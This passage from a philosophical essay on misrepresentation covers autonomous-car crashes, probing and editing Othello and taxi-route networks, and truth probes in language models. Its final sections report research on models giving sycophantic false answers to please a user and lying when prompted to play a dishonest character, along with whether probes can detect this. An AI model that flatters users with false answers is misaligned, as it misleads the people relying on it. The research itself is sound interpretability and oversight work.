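The Cruise car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan accurately, and its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way. After the Nissan hit her, the software classed her as a pedestrian only intermittently. It still detected that something was in the space ahead, and began to brake a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a human driver would probably not have avoided this second collision either.

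But a human driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on.

The software's response depended on which side of the car had been involved in the collision, which it determined from the last position it had for the object. The woman was in front of the car, but the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, for which the response was to pull over to the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop.

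The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not count it as an acceptable place to stop. The car moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman underneath. It stopped again only because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera had shown the woman's feet and lower legs since the collision, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

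Carrier Management (2024) reports that the woman survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

### False states, coarse states and misuse

One way to sort these failures is by whether the response would have been appropriate if the state behind it had been true. In San Francisco the state was false, but the response would have been appropriate had it been true, at least by the designers' standards, because they wanted the car to pull over after a side impact. The same goes for the prediction in Tempe that a vehicle was travelling along the next lane, since a car has no reason to brake for a vehicle that is staying in its own lane.

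The class "other" was accurate, since it meant only that the system did not know what the object was. But it was too coarse to predict a path from, so the software falsely predicted that the object would stay where it was. The list of goals was also too coarse, because it had no entry for crossing the road outside a crosswalk, which is what the woman was doing.

A coarse internal state can be harmless. The Cruise software treated pedestrians and all other small objects alike when it chose its response to a collision. Exponent therefore concluded that the car's difficulty classifying the woman as a pedestrian had not affected what it did after hitting her. The car still needed to register where she was.

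In the last 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash, the system had correctly registered that the car was about to hit something, but it did not act on this information for a second. This was misuse rather than misrepresentation. The system still classed the woman as a bicycle, but a car should brake for a bicycle too. The delay probably mattered a good deal. Police determined that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. By a rough calculation, braking that hard at once, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold, would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 20.

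Uber's engineers added the delay because a car that brakes violently for nothing is dangerous. It applied only when the car would have had to brake hard. Had the system made the same prediction earlier, it would have slowed down or steered away without waiting. One could argue that the state meant only "possible collision", and that waiting a second was a sensible response to it. This is a serious objection on a theory like Millikan's, where content depends on how the consumer responds, but it is hard to see why the need to brake harder should make a prediction's content more tentative.

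### Whether the errors explain what the cars did

Shea holds that correct representation explains successful behaviour and misrepresentation explains failure. He judges a theory of content by whether it makes sense of this pattern, and he distrusts intuitions about what inner states represent.

The pattern holds in Tempe only if a correct prediction would have changed the outcome. The table below compares the car's distance from the point of impact with the distance it needed to stop. The stopping distances are estimates based on the car's speed and braking limits, and they ignore any lag in the brakes.

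| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9 | 74 m | 42 m |
| 2.5 | 48 m | 42 m |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 40 m |

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the system predicted that a vehicle would continue along the next lane. If it had predicted the woman's actual path, the car could have stopped well short of her, and the one-second delay would not have applied.

Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. In the simulation, the system classed the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she was crossing, and braked in time. This is close to an intervention on the states themselves, and the behaviour changed as we would expect if they had their supposed content. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, but the delay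 would have made no difference, because a car travelling at 45 mph can stop within 88 metres by braking at about 2.3 metres per second squared, a third of the old limit.

The end of the San Francisco accident does not fit Shea's pattern, because a false state led to a success. Stopping was the right thing to do, but the car stopped because its software registered a malfunction, and Exponent found no fault in the car that could have contributed to the accident. The success was lucky, and it came only after the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Shea's pattern can allow for lucky successes, as long as they are not the usual way a system succeeds.

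### Whether a causal account leaves anything out

A sceptic about content can accept all these times and distances and still deny that representation had anything to do with the crash. On the sceptic's account, every step had a physical cause, and meaning was not one of those causes. Laser light and radio waves bounced off the woman and her bicycle. Some numbers in the computer's memory changed, other numbers changed as a result, and no signal reached the brakes.

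Shea agrees that such an account is always available in principle. He gives the example of Moniac, a computer that uses water in tanks to work out how money flows through the British economy. The water moves because of its physical properties and those of the pipes, and it would move the same way even if the water levels represented nothing.

In some cases the causal account is also all we need. In an example Shea borrows from Ramsey, a finger pulls a rifle's trigger, the firing pin shoots forward and the cartridge goes off. We could add that the pin's movement represents the finger's movement, but that would only relabel one step in the chain.

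Shea thinks that content is useful in an explanation when many different inputs lead to the same kind of result. In Tempe, different sensor readings led the software through several combinations of class and predicted path in about four seconds. A purely causal account would list these combinations one by one, but they all shared an error about where the woman was going, which was into the path of the car.

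None of these states triggered the routine for avoiding obstacles, so the sceptic might answer that they also had something in common inside the computer. That explains why the car kept going. But the same internal condition is harmless on an empty road, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. To explain why it led to a collision this time, we have to mention how it was related to the woman's actual position.

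The sceptic could also mention that relation, and say that the two did not match, without using the word "representation". Shea replies that someone who accepts that such patterns exist and help to explain behaviour disagrees with him only about a label.

This reply works less well against Egan, who accepts that talk of content is useful but regards it as a gloss that theorists add to the real explanation. An engineer who knew Uber's software well could have found the fault from a list of codes and distances. But that list would be no help with the Cruise car, which ran different software and made a different kind of mistake. A frontal collision registered as a side impact has no code or sensor reading in common with a pedestrian registered as a vehicle in the next lane. The two errors are alike because in each case the software was wrong about where a woman was or where she was heading,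 and the car then acted in a way that would have been reasonable if the software had been right.

Content could explain a car's behaviour without being an extra force inside the computer, even if electrical signals cause everything the car does. Shea draws here on a distinction made by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. A square peg's squareness explains why it won't go into a round hole of the same area, even if particular bits of wood block it. This explanation is useful because it applies to any such peg, whatever its material, and an explanation in terms of content could be useful in the same way.

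### Learning from mistakes

Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that we need misrepresentation to explain how rational agents fail. In their example, a student named Alice waits at a bus stop for a bus that usually comes at 9:05, unaware that the service ended the day before. If Alice is rational and has an adequate picture of her situation, she will choose a way that is likely to get her to the university. Waiting for this bus is unlikely to get her there, so either she is irrational or her picture is inadequate, and nothing suggests that she is irrational.

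This shows only that Alice does not represent her situation adequately, which would also be true if she represented nothing. To show that she misrepresents it, we need to add that something keeps her on the bench and that she would leave if she heard that the service had ended. A false belief that the bus is coming explains both.

Bielecka and Miłkowski's second argument is that when an agent fails, adjusts and then does better, it improves because its representations have become more accurate. They don't apply this to every system that corrects itself, since a simple feedback mechanism can adjust its model without being sensitive to what the model represents. They find that sensitivity in systems that check a model's accuracy against several sources of feedback.

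Uber's engineers did the learning that investigators documented in the Tempe case, and they had to know what kind of mistake they were correcting. They made false predictions less likely by having the system keep the tracking history and by adding a new goal for pedestrians. Neither change would have helped a system that predicted a collision correctly and then waited a second before braking, so the engineers had to remove the delay separately.

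The Cruise car had evidence of its mistake. Its cameras captured the woman's legs, and its traction control reacted 3.8 seconds after the collision because her body was resisting the car's movement. The robot vacuum cleaner can use a bump against a glass door to correct its map, but the Cruise software never used this evidence to revise its conclusion that the impact had been at the side. Two seconds after the traction control reacted, the mismatch between the wheels had grown large enough for the software to order an immediate stop, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

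## Networks that track a game board or a city's streets

Uber's engineers chose the classes "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so investigators knew what to look for in the car's records. When a neural network learns from examples, nobody labels its internal states. The network turns each input into thousands of numbers, called activations, and if some of them represent a game board or a street corner, researchers have to find out which.

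### Probes, edits and corrections

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three tests for whether a network's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property.

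Researchers test whether activations contain information about a property by training a probe, a small program that predicts the property from the activations. Suppose a network had only two activations, *a* and *b*, and a probe for one square of a board calculated *a* − 2*b*, predicting "occupied" if the result was positive and "empty" otherwise. Activations of 3 and 1 would give 1, so the probe would predict "occupied", while activations of 1 and 2 would give −3, so it would predict "empty". Researchers adjust the weights, here 1 and −2, on examples where they know the answer, then count the probe's mistakes on new examples. This is a linear probe, like the linear decoders that Baker and colleagues describe. A nonlinear probe can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

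To check whether a network uses a property that probes can recover, researchers change the activations so that probes can no longer recover it, while trying to leave all other information alone. They then see whether the output gets worse in the way they would expect. Harding gives the example of a language model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably damaged something else.

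The test for misrepresentation starts with an error in the model's output. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then judges the sentence grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

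Harding offers these tests as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition, and she specifies the task herself instead of asking whether training determines it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar conditions on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Testing for misrepresentation is still useful in practice, because fixing a network that has the wrong information is different from fixing one that has none.

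### A network that learned from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with four discs in the centre at the start. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves records only the squares where players placed new discs.

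In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT, built like a language model, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square that a player can choose. The researchers gave it no rules, no picture of the board, and no information that B4 is next to C4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

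On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. The rate was 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorization cannot explain this success. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of the possibilities, and its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent.

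Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7 per cent for the network trained on random games, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. They concluded that the trained network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board if it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. It was right on 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 75 per cent when discs were classified as black or white. Earlier linear probes had failed because researchers had labelled the discs by colour. The player about to move is black on one turn and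 white on the next, so a probe for colour would have to reverse its reading every turn, which fixed weights cannot do.

### Why an edit is better evidence than a probe

An accurate probe might be computing the board itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that Othello-GPT's activations preserve only the list of moves, and that the probe has learned the rules and works out the board from the list. Probes of an untrained network are more accurate than always guessing "empty", because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input.

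Li and colleagues therefore picked a square, adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified the disc there as black instead of white, and let the network finish its prediction. If the altered board had, say, nine legal moves, they compared these with the network's top nine predictions and counted every move that was wrongly included or left out. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both measured against the altered boards.

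Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector to the activations. In the two-number example, adding the probe's weights, 1 and −2, to activations of 1 and 2 gives 2 and 0, which changes the probe's reading from "empty" to "occupied". In Othello-GPT, this method cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when it changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when it erased a disc.

We would not expect the edits to produce the right new moves if only the probe computed the board. Li and colleagues also edited the network's state to represent 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This counts against the objection that the edits changed the network's record of the moves, so that it responded as if to a different game, because no legal list of moves leads to those boards.

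*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in editing: the more thoroughly an edit changes the property researchers want to change, the more it tends to disturb other properties. This matters less in Othello than in most studies of language, because the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal when a disc changes colour.

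The edited network also provides a clear case of error. Suppose the moves so far have put a white disc on E6, and the researchers edit the activations to represent it as black. The network then proposes moves that would be legal if the disc were black, including some that are illegal in the actual game. Its response fits the false state, as the Cruise car's did when it represented the collision as a side impact.

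The error does not always last. In one example, Li and colleagues edited the square C4 at the fifth of the network's eight layers, and at the next layer the probe read the original colour again. The edit lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. Later layers also use activations from earlier in the list of moves, which the edit did not change, so they may simply recompute the square's colour and overwrite the false value. The correction therefore may not be the error detection that Bickhard asks for, although it resembles it. The robot vacuum cleaner compares its readings with its map, but nothing in these results shows that Othello-GPT makes any comparison.

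Researchers caused this error, so it shows only that the network's activations can misrepresent a board, which is all Harding's definition requires. But her procedure for testing whether misrepresentation caused a particular failure requires naturally occurring failures, and the network trained on random games hardly ever fails.

### A board or a bundle of local rules

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello network's computations amount to "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model of the game. One such heuristic might be "if someone has just played D3, and D4 holds an opponent's disc and D5 one of the player's own, change the owner of D4". Enough rules like this could keep the whole board up to date without a general rule for flipping trapped lines of discs.

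This concerns how the network works out the board, and the result can still be a representation. The robot vacuum cleaner also builds its map by applying a simple rule to one square at a time. It would be a stronger objection to the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board if the network could choose its moves without using that representation.

The network can apparently sometimes predict legal moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. There are fewer empty squares by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder cues may be enough. But edits to the network's internal board still worked in late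 positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to have more than one way of predicting moves, and one of them still uses the board.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello could use the board for a new task. They gave every board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small sample of labelled games, and checked whether different move sequences that lead to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of Othello-GPT's type scored 0.70, and one that had never learned Othello scored 0.71. The networks trained on Othello also tended to give the same label to different boards that had the same legal moves.

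In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but even a wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one. The researchers conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

The edits show what guides the network's moves now, whereas the labels show what it carries over when it learns another task. A thermostat's strip controls a furnace and would not help forecast the weather, but nobody denies on that ground that it represents temperature. The result does count against the stronger claim that the network has a general-purpose model of the board.

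In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) present evidence that language models can learn to represent the Othello board. They tested seven models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision. The features were also very similar across models.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

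In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride listed the start, the destination and then every turn as a compass direction, such as "N" or "SW". One network was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and a third on random walks.

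All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100 per cent of the time, and linear probes recovered the taxi's current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a program tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions.

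Vafa and colleagues therefore looked more than one turn ahead. If two rides reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation possible for one is possible for the other, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations for both. They call the score on this test "compression". They also tested the networks with detours, sometimes replacing the network's turn with another legal one chosen at random.

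| Training rides | Compression (1 is perfect) | Valid rides, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on random wanderings was by far the most robust, perhaps because those routes reach so many places from so many directions. But even this network produced valid rides only 51 per cent of the time when detours, again at 75 per cent of turns, forced it to take the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

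Vafa and colleagues had this network generate rides for 6,400 pairs of start and destination to see what map the rides implied. An algorithm then drew the streets that would make those rides possible, adding a false street only when no real one would work. The result contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. The researchers also took correct rides and added random mistakes at the network's error rate. The map from those rides looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's problem was an incoherent map rather than a few random mistakes.

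The same tests distinguished the two versions of Othello-GPT, which had scored about equally on earlier measures. The version trained on random games usually treated two openings alike if they led to the same board, and it handled detours almost perfectly, but the championship version did neither.

In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues extended the argument to physics. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. When they searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law of gravitation, and in three of them the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different parts of its data.

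### A false map, many partial maps or none

A network may produce an illegal turn for different reasons. Suppose a taxi is at a corner where it can go only north or south, and the network sends it east. The network's map may include a nonexistent street leading east from that corner. The network may instead have no map, and have learned to produce "east" from similar lists of turns. Or it may have an accurate map but represent the taxi at another corner, where going east is legal, like the robot vacuum cleaner that someone carried from the kitchen to the bedroom.

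Each explanation predicts something different inside the network. If the network has a single false map, the same false street should appear whenever the taxi reaches a given corner, whatever its destination. If it has many partial maps, probes and edits should work in some districts or on some kinds of route and fail elsewhere. If it has no map, editing the taxi's position should have no systematic effect. If the map is accurate but the position is wrong, correcting the position should eliminate the illegal turns.

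Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, ran these checks on the network trained on random wanderings. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection to get a vector for that intersection, then used these vectors to read the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the reading was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

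They then "teleported" the taxi between pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the destination but needed different turns to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector from the activations and added the other's. The network then output the right turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It did so 8 per cent of the time when they used the vectors of random intersections, and never without the edit.

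A network could represent intersections without representing how streets connect them, so Beckmann and colleagues tested the streets separately. They added an intersection's vector, fed the network a turn and measured which intersection's signal grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The vectors also contain enough information to work out latitude and longitude quite accurately, but the researchers do not show that the network uses this information, so that part of the structural correspondence may play no role in what the network does.

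So this network has a largely accurate map and uses it. Its illegal turns come mostly from errors in tracking its position. The network packs the vectors for over 4,500 intersections into a small part of the available space, so they overlap, and a strong signal for one intersection partly activates others. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the noise grows. A wrong intersection can then have the strongest signal, and the network proposes a turn that would be legal there.

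Beckmann and colleagues corrected this by adding the true intersection's vector after every move. In a test like the one behind the spaghetti-like map, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, so about two thirds of the faulty rides disappeared. This applies Harding's test for misrepresentation to failures that nobody had deliberately caused. But success with detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so a wrong position cannot fully explain those failures.

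These results also explain why random mistakes did not reproduce the strange map. The network's own mistakes cluster on long and unusual rides and often follow the streets of some other corner. In the pairs of rides that Beckmann and colleagues checked, the network failed the compression test even though it gave the correct intersection for both rides at the point where they met, and the errors began later.

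The taxi example also shows a gap in Harding's procedure. The network gives similar vectors to intersections with the same legal turns, so when it confuses two of them, the next turn is usually legal anyway. Correcting the position would then barely improve that turn, and by Harding's test the activations would not count as misrepresenting anything. But the teleportation results give us good reason to say that they represent the taxi as at the wrong corner. Harding accepts that an incorrect representation need not always harm performance, so a fairer test would measure performance over the rest of the ride as well as on the next turn.

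About a quarter of the illegal turns occurred even though the correct intersection had the strongest signal, because weaker signals for other intersections together favoured an illegal direction. A probe that reports only the most probable intersection would not reveal the error. Harding's procedure can handle this case because it compares all the probabilities a probe assigns with the truth, so a state can count as partly wrong.

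In the two networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, and teleportation usually worked for only about 15 and 17 per cent. (The 91 per cent that Vafa and colleagues reported came from a different kind of probe and was an average over rides, which busy intersections can raise.) But both networks had a working "compass", a set of activations that gives the direction of the destination and steers the taxi towards it. The networks seem to combine this compass with fragments of a map, which may be enough on familiar routes and would explain why a few detours ruin their performance.

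### When similarity is due to chance

All these conclusions come from examining and altering one network at a time. Other research compares networks with each other. In 2024 Huh and colleagues reported that as vision and language models become more capable, they arrange pictures and captions in increasingly similar ways. To explain this, they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

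Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of this similarity comes from the size of the networks. Many measures of similarity start from the correlations between every activation in one network and every activation in the other. Suppose the networks have widths *d*₁ and *d*₂, meaning the number of activations in a layer, and researchers compare them on *n* inputs. Even if the two sets of activations are independent, the squared correlations (strictly, covariances of activations with unit variance) add up on average to

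*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1)

Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the total. The usual measures divide by a quantity that also grows with width, but this removes only part of the effect, so wider networks still look more alike by chance.

Deeper networks also have more chances of a lucky match, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

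Gröger and colleagues measured the effect of chance by shuffling the data. They paired each picture with the wrong caption, calculated the similarity again and repeated this many times. They then counted only the similarity above a threshold that 95 per cent of the shuffled scores did not exceed. If the real score is 0.40, the threshold is 0.25 and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

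After this correction, the best-known measure of overall similarity no longer rose steadily with the size of the models. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

With another measure, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. For each picture, this measure finds the ten others that the vision model treats as most similar, does the same for the caption in the language model, and counts how many of the ten appear in both sets. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, chance gives an overlap of about 1 per cent, however wide the networks are. The models' representations increasingly match in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart those things are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions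 that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not be simply between local and overall structure.

Landau and Keren take the result as a practical warning against inferring what a model represents from correlations alone, since larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. The same caution applies to the similar board features that Yuan and Søgaard found in seven models, which are impressive only to the extent that the similarity exceeds chance. Probes also need a comparison, which is why Li and colleagues probed an untrained network and Beckmann and colleagues tried edits with random intersections.

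Correcting for chance would not solve the disjunction problem. If two Othello networks both represented a white disc on C4 as black whenever a game went a certain way, their activations could match perfectly even though both were wrong about C4.

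## Whether language models have beliefs

When researchers edit Othello-GPT so that it represents a white disc as black, the illegal moves it makes would be legal if the disc were black. A false sentence from a large language model is harder to interpret. If a chatbot writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia", it may have the capital wrong. But its user may have asked it to play a contestant who loses a quiz or to continue a list of common misconceptions, or may have insisted that the capital is Sydney.

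Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built test cases for two of these possibilities. In one set, they paired true and false statements with a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a false statement was what the user had asked for. In the other, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions with no context, to establish its usual answers. They then asked again with an invented biography of the user, such as someone with a doctorate in mathematics who believed the answer was A, and collected the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. They call this sycophantic lying, though a model that switched might also have been treating the expert's opinion as evidence.

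The same false sentence from a language model could come from a mistake, a performance or flattery. To tell these apart, researchers either examine the model's internal states or compare its answers to many different questions.

### Four conditions on a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for a language model's beliefs inside the model. We can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose which one to bet a dollar on, but a language model can't receive a dollar and may not care about money. However, researchers can read and change every number in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and that helps determine the model's output. They give four conditions for calling an internal state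 belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Paris is in France" is marked false |
| Coherence | The marks fit together logically and survive rewording | "Seven is larger than two" is marked true and "Two is smaller than seven" false |
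| Uniformity | One way of reading the marks works for every subject | A reading that works for cities fails for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the marks to produce its output | Changing the marks changes nothing |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on settled questions. Beliefs can be false, but true ones are supposed to help explain why the models do so well. The two compare this requirement to the "principle of charity" of Donald Davidson, the philosopher who imagined Swampman. To understand someone who speaks an unknown language, we must first assume that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining. Once we have a reliable way to read true beliefs, we can use it to look for false ones. Unlike Harding, Herrmann and Levinstein don't add a condition about misrepresentation, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one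 wrongly.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers usually look for such marks by training a linear probe on the model's activations for sentences they have labelled true or false. The probe's weights define a "truth direction", and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the sentence as true.

A probe that classifies sentences accurately may not be detecting truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified over 80 per cent of a set of common facts correctly. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. In data of this kind, many properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by most Westerners, and a probe can learn one of them instead.

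Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced probes' trouble with negation to particular layers of the network. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of a small Llama model on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested it on negated sentences. Their score is the chance that a probe gives a higher value to a random true sentence than to a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. Probes from the fourth layer onward were almost perfect on plain sentences, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated ones. One explanation is that these layers represent whether the city and country match, regardless of whether the sentence is negated.

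| Sentence | Do the city and country go together? | Is the sentence true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

A probe that responds to the middle column gets the first two sentences right and the last two wrong. By the middle layers, probes trained only on plain sentences also worked on negated ones, so the model's states are more coherent there than in earlier layers.

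The best-known positive results come from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that truth directions carry over from one subject to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier given the wording but not the activations. After training on comparisons of numbers and testing on translations from Spanish, the classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The probes were right 97 per cent of the time, in models with 13 billion parameters and in models with 70 billion. Because the two subjects share so little vocabulary, this is strong evidence that the probes found something more general than wording.

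The probes did much worse on a seemingly easier test, in which they were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. The smaller model's probe was right only 7 per cent of the time, and the larger model's 55 per cent. The wording-only classifier got everything wrong, presumably because the numbers that made a "larger than" statement true made the matching "smaller than" statement false. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports a related failure of coherence, in which superficial changes to a statement's presentation made its truth harder to read from the activations, even in models that usually answered correctly.

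### Falsehoods that the probes miss

Ying and colleagues tested uniformity by training probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logical truths and facts within stories, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the other four, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers and the dishonest character's statements. A probe trained on the dishonest character's statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it tended to reverse true and false.

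However, a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specific truth directions, and that training on a single subject often fails to find the general ones. They also found that sycophantic answers look less like other falsehoods after the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy before this chat training and 0.62 after it.

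Statements that require reasoning pose another problem for uniformity. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The models therefore did represent whether the statements about five cities were true, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so this may not hold for larger ones.

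Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the directions. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. This seems to count against uniformity, but a person can also read a sentence aloud without considering whether it is true, so perhaps we should expect a belief-like state only when the task calls for a judgement.

### Whether the model uses the direction

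Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses its representation of truth by asking it whether statements were true while moving its activations along the truth direction. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is harder to test for beliefs than for a representation of an Othello board, because a belief's effects depend on the believer's goals. For example, true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, but the two will say different things.

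In one imagined test, the model advises someone who is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an edit makes the model represent "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend the newspaper, which gives some protection. If it recommends the apple, the edit has probably damaged something else.

Ying and colleagues found a conflict between use and uniformity. They shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along different truth directions and measured how this changed the likelihood of the correct answer relative to an incorrect one. If the correct answer was ten times as likely as the incorrect one before the shift, the average shift along a specific direction would make it about 10.5 times as likely, and a shift along the general direction about 9.3 times. So the general direction, which is the easiest to read across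 subjects, slightly harmed performance. One reason may be that all the test questions were factual, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy. Another may be that the general direction is only a mixture of specific ones, and the model uses only the specific ones.

In these experiments, no single direction meets all four conditions well. Herrmann and Levinstein would allow that a model might track truth piecemeal. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not find out what they are by monitoring a single state.

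### Training a model to bake cakes at 450 degrees

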